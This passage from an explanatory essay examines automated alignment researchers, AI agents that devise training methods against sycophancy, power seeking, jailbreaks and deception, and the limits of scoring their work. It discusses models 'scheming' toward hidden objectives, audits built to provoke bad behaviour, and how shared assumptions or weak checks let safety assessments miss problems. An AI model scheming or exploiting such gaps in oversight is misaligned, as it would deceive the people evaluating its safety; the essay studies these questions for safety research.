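The AARs tended to settle on one approach to each failure. On sycophancy, 98% of their methods trained the target model on its own non-sycophantic answers, following a 2023 paper by Wei and colleagues that used simple synthetic data. On power seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the dominant literature on each failure. That is plausible, but the agents may also have known the standard methods from training, or copied the methods that led the scoreboard early.

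The agents did sometimes change methods. On jailbreaks and the failure to admit uncertainty, they switched from supervised fine-tuning to preference optimisation once the latter scored better.

It is less clear whether the narrow focus hurt the agents' performance. Chen and colleagues sorted the methods into families and found that diversity stayed roughly flat, declining slightly, while the best score kept rising. They conclude that broad exploration isn't associated with better performance. But a best-so-far score can never fall, so it would tend to rise whether or not the agents explored widely. The agents also gained about four fifths of their final score in the first quarter of a run, when most teams had not yet settled on one mechanism.

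Similar ideas can also come from quite different reading lists. For deception, the best human proposal and the best AAR method shared the core idea of training the model to answer under pressure as it would answer a neutral question. Their related-work sections cite 14 works in total and share only two, both of which describe earlier versions of the approach. One is the sycophancy paper by Wei and colleagues. Two researchers may therefore need only a couple of sources in common to reach the same idea. Unlike the AAR's paper, the human proposal also cited a study that had already tested the approach on Gemma-2-2B, the model in question.

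Chen and colleagues then tried to force the agents away from the standard methods in two extra runs. An AAR could train a method only if a language model with web search rated it as sufficiently surprising given the earlier literature, so the agents had to use the literature partly to learn what to avoid. The novelty rating of the winning method rose from 39 to 64 out of 100 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. The human ideas were rated 36 and 41, respectively.

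On the benchmarks, the novel method beat the ordinary one for sycophancy and matched it for power seeking. The researchers also used Petri, an automated audit in which one model invents scenarios to provoke bad behaviour in another. In this audit, the novel method was much safer for power seeking, but for sycophancy it was worse than the ordinary method and barely better than no training. There was one run for each failure, so the results show that unconventional methods can work, but not how often.

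### Different starting points

A person could also set the research direction. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, each of whom had written a paper on one of the failures and had up to eight hours to develop an idea. They started a new AAR run with each idea and told the AARs to implement it faithfully, improve on it, and abandon it only if something else clearly worked better. These 30 runs did about as well as 30 runs in which the AARs chose their own direction.

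Both groups had read the same literature, so the experiment doesn't test whether human-chosen sources help. The guided agents did get a few expert-picked sources, because they received each researcher's full proposal, which cited earlier work. But any benefit from those sources would be hard to detect when every agent already had a survey. Language models also rated the human ideas no more novel than the AARs' own, which suggests that the researchers often proposed directions the agents would have explored anyway.

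Giving each agent in a team a different human idea didn't help either. Chen and colleagues compared teams with no human idea, teams that shared one idea, and teams whose five agents each had a different idea. Over seven runs of each on jailbreaks, their scores were statistically indistinguishable.

The researchers measured the variety of methods by entropy, from 0 bits when all recent methods belong to one family to 3 bits when they are spread evenly over eight. Teams with five ideas started at 1.9 bits and teams with one shared idea at 1.5. The difference disappeared within about 20 methods, and in the second half of the runs all three kinds of team were near 0.4. The agents' starting points apparently mattered little when they had a quick score and a shared scoreboard.

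An earlier Anthropic study got a different result. Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026), set nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 to work on a problem called weak-to-strong supervision. The task is to train a strong model using only labels from a weaker one, much as people may one day have to supervise AI that is more capable than they are. The score is the performance gap recovered:

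PGR = (trained model − weak teacher) / (strong model trained on correct labels − weak teacher)

If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the model trained on its labels 70%, and a model trained on correct labels 80%, the performance gap recovered (PGR) is 0.5. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days.

Those nine agents had different, deliberately vague starting points. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, gives examples such as using tools for examining a model's internal activity, or changing the weight of different training examples. A second team of nine, which had no assigned starting points, soon converged on a few ideas, such as having the model learn from its own labels, and progressed more slowly than the first. It still scored almost three times as high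 as the human baseline.

Chance might explain some of the disagreement, since Wen and colleagues ran only one team of each kind. The form of the guidance also differed. An agent given vague directions can find its own sources, but most of those choices are already made in a finished proposal. In Wen and colleagues' preliminary tests, agents did much worse when Claude had generated a pool of specific ideas for them in advance, many of which sounded principled but didn't work. The agents working on jailbreaks also shared a survey, which could have led them back to the same methods even though they started differently.

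Wen and colleagues also compared three ways for agents to read one another's findings: a database searched by keyword, a search service meant for deeper retrieval, and a complete copy of the findings in each agent's own workspace. The local copies worked best. Even with the deeper service, agents mostly wrote keyword-like queries, but with local copies they could browse and come across results they wouldn't have known to search for. Bates made a similar case for browsing shelves and journal volumes. Wen and colleagues made their observations during development and did not test them at full scale.

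Careful source choice may matter less where a quick and objective score exists, as with the 0.97 result. Anthropic suggests that many cheap experiments could make up for a lack of research taste, which is reasonable in such cases, but it acknowledges that most alignment problems cannot be scored this easily.

### When no score reveals the gap

*Can we safely automate alignment research?* (Carlsmith, 2025) divides research by how people judge it. In "number-go-up" work, people check whether a measurement improved. In "normal science", they ask whether an experiment was sound, whether a hypothesis fits the data, and what the hypothesis predicts. In "conceptual research", such as devising an overall safety strategy, they have no experiment or proof to settle the matter, so they must rely on thinking and arguing. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating the empirical kinds of alignment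 research, since people have a good record of judging normal science. He is more worried about conceptual research, because people often disagree about it for a long time without reaching a resolution.

Both Anthropic studies are number-go-up research, and their scores can expose a gap in an agent's reading. For example, the librarians might leave out the literature on catastrophic forgetting. If an AAR then trains a model to stop flattering users and the model gets worse at mathematics, the scoring program rejects the method, and the AAR has a reason to look for papers on forgetting. Something like this may have happened in the sycophancy run, because the AAR that added the entry on forgetting noted that it could help a small model keep its general abilities.

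But a score exposes only the gaps it measures, and only if they are large enough. The check on general abilities could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The reported methods passed it even though they lowered the models' instruction-following scores for all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. An agent whose method passes has little reason to read more about forgetting, even though better reading might have prevented the loss.

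The choice of benchmarks also affects how good a method looks. When Chen and colleagues scored one team on a single prompt-injection benchmark, its best method closed 70.9% of the headroom. The same method closed 2.0% on a second prompt-injection benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse. Whoever picks the benchmarks therefore makes an important source choice on the agents' behalf. In *Automated alignment runs are hard to study*, researchers at Arcadia Impact report a related problem from their own runs, which is that the measures agents try to improve often miss the spirit of an alignment question.

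The danger is greater when the research produces a judgment about safety. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Bowkis, Buhl, Pfau and Irving of the UK's AI Security Institute, considers a programme in which AI agents help estimate the probability that the next model is "scheming", or pursuing a hidden objective. It argues that such an estimate could be badly wrong even if every agent is trying to help and every individual paper is correct, because the papers may share an assumption. In its example, ten papers suggest that a model is safe, but all of them rely on the same theory of how models behave.

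Some invented numbers show how much this can matter. Suppose a reader starts with a 50% probability that the model is scheming, and each of the ten papers reports a result that is twice as likely if it isn't. If the papers are independent, they multiply the odds against scheming by 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which leaves a probability of about 0.1%. Now suppose that the results mean nothing if the shared theory is wrong, and that after reading everything the reader gives this a 20% chance. The probability of scheming is then

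0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.101

or about 10%, a hundred times higher. To make this correction, the reader has to know that the theory is in doubt. An agent that searches in the theory's own vocabulary will mostly find papers that accept it, and could return all ten without the one that challenges it.

Bowkis and colleagues point out that people who simplify the problem by having an agent pick a few key papers to study closely still have to trust the agent's judgment of which papers matter. They also list judging whether a body of research is broad enough among the tasks that people supervise poorly. A person can check an agent's claim that a certain paper is missing by reading that paper, but there is no equivalent check for a claim that nothing is missing.

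Using more agents may not help much, since copies of one model share their training and are likely to overlook the same papers. Combining the evidence more carefully also has limits. In a LessWrong discussion of *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, one commenter argued that no method of combining evidence can make up for what the original framing left out. The commenter gave the example of aircraft in the 1980s and 1990s that flew into the ground while their autopilots worked exactly as specified. The engineers had tested whether the automation met its specification, but the explanation of how it confused pilots came from researchers in another field, human factors.

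Human reviewers also miss papers, and science usually recovers because later experiments expose the mistake. Carlsmith expects much of alignment research to work like this. He also expects that automated empirical research could help people find better ways to evaluate conceptual research. Bowkis and colleagues reply that a company could release a dangerous model before anybody finds the error in a safety assessment. The disagreement therefore depends partly on when errors are found. A missing paper could do a great deal of harm if only the release would reveal the gap, but little if an experiment would reveal it before the decision to release.

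Where nobody can judge a conclusion directly, Carlsmith suggests also examining the process that produced it. For source choice, this would mean reading the agent's queries and the papers it rejected. This is laborious. The Arcadia Impact researchers found that each run produced a couple of hundred batches of jargon-heavy changes, and that people who looked through them often came away with the wrong impression.

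A proposal by Bowkis and colleagues could automate part of the work. They suggest having agents condense a large body of research into a few new, highly informative studies, then testing whether a second agent can predict the conclusions of the whole body from those studies alone. A tester could score a reading list similarly, by giving the second agent only the chosen papers and asking it to predict what the rejected ones found. If the rejected papers include one showing that a popular honesty test is easy to fool, and the second agent predicts that the test is reliable, the list has left out something important. This method needs no answer key, but it works only for papers that the first agent found and rejected. On INSPIRE, even the best agent lost most of the value of the useful papers because they never appeared in its search results.
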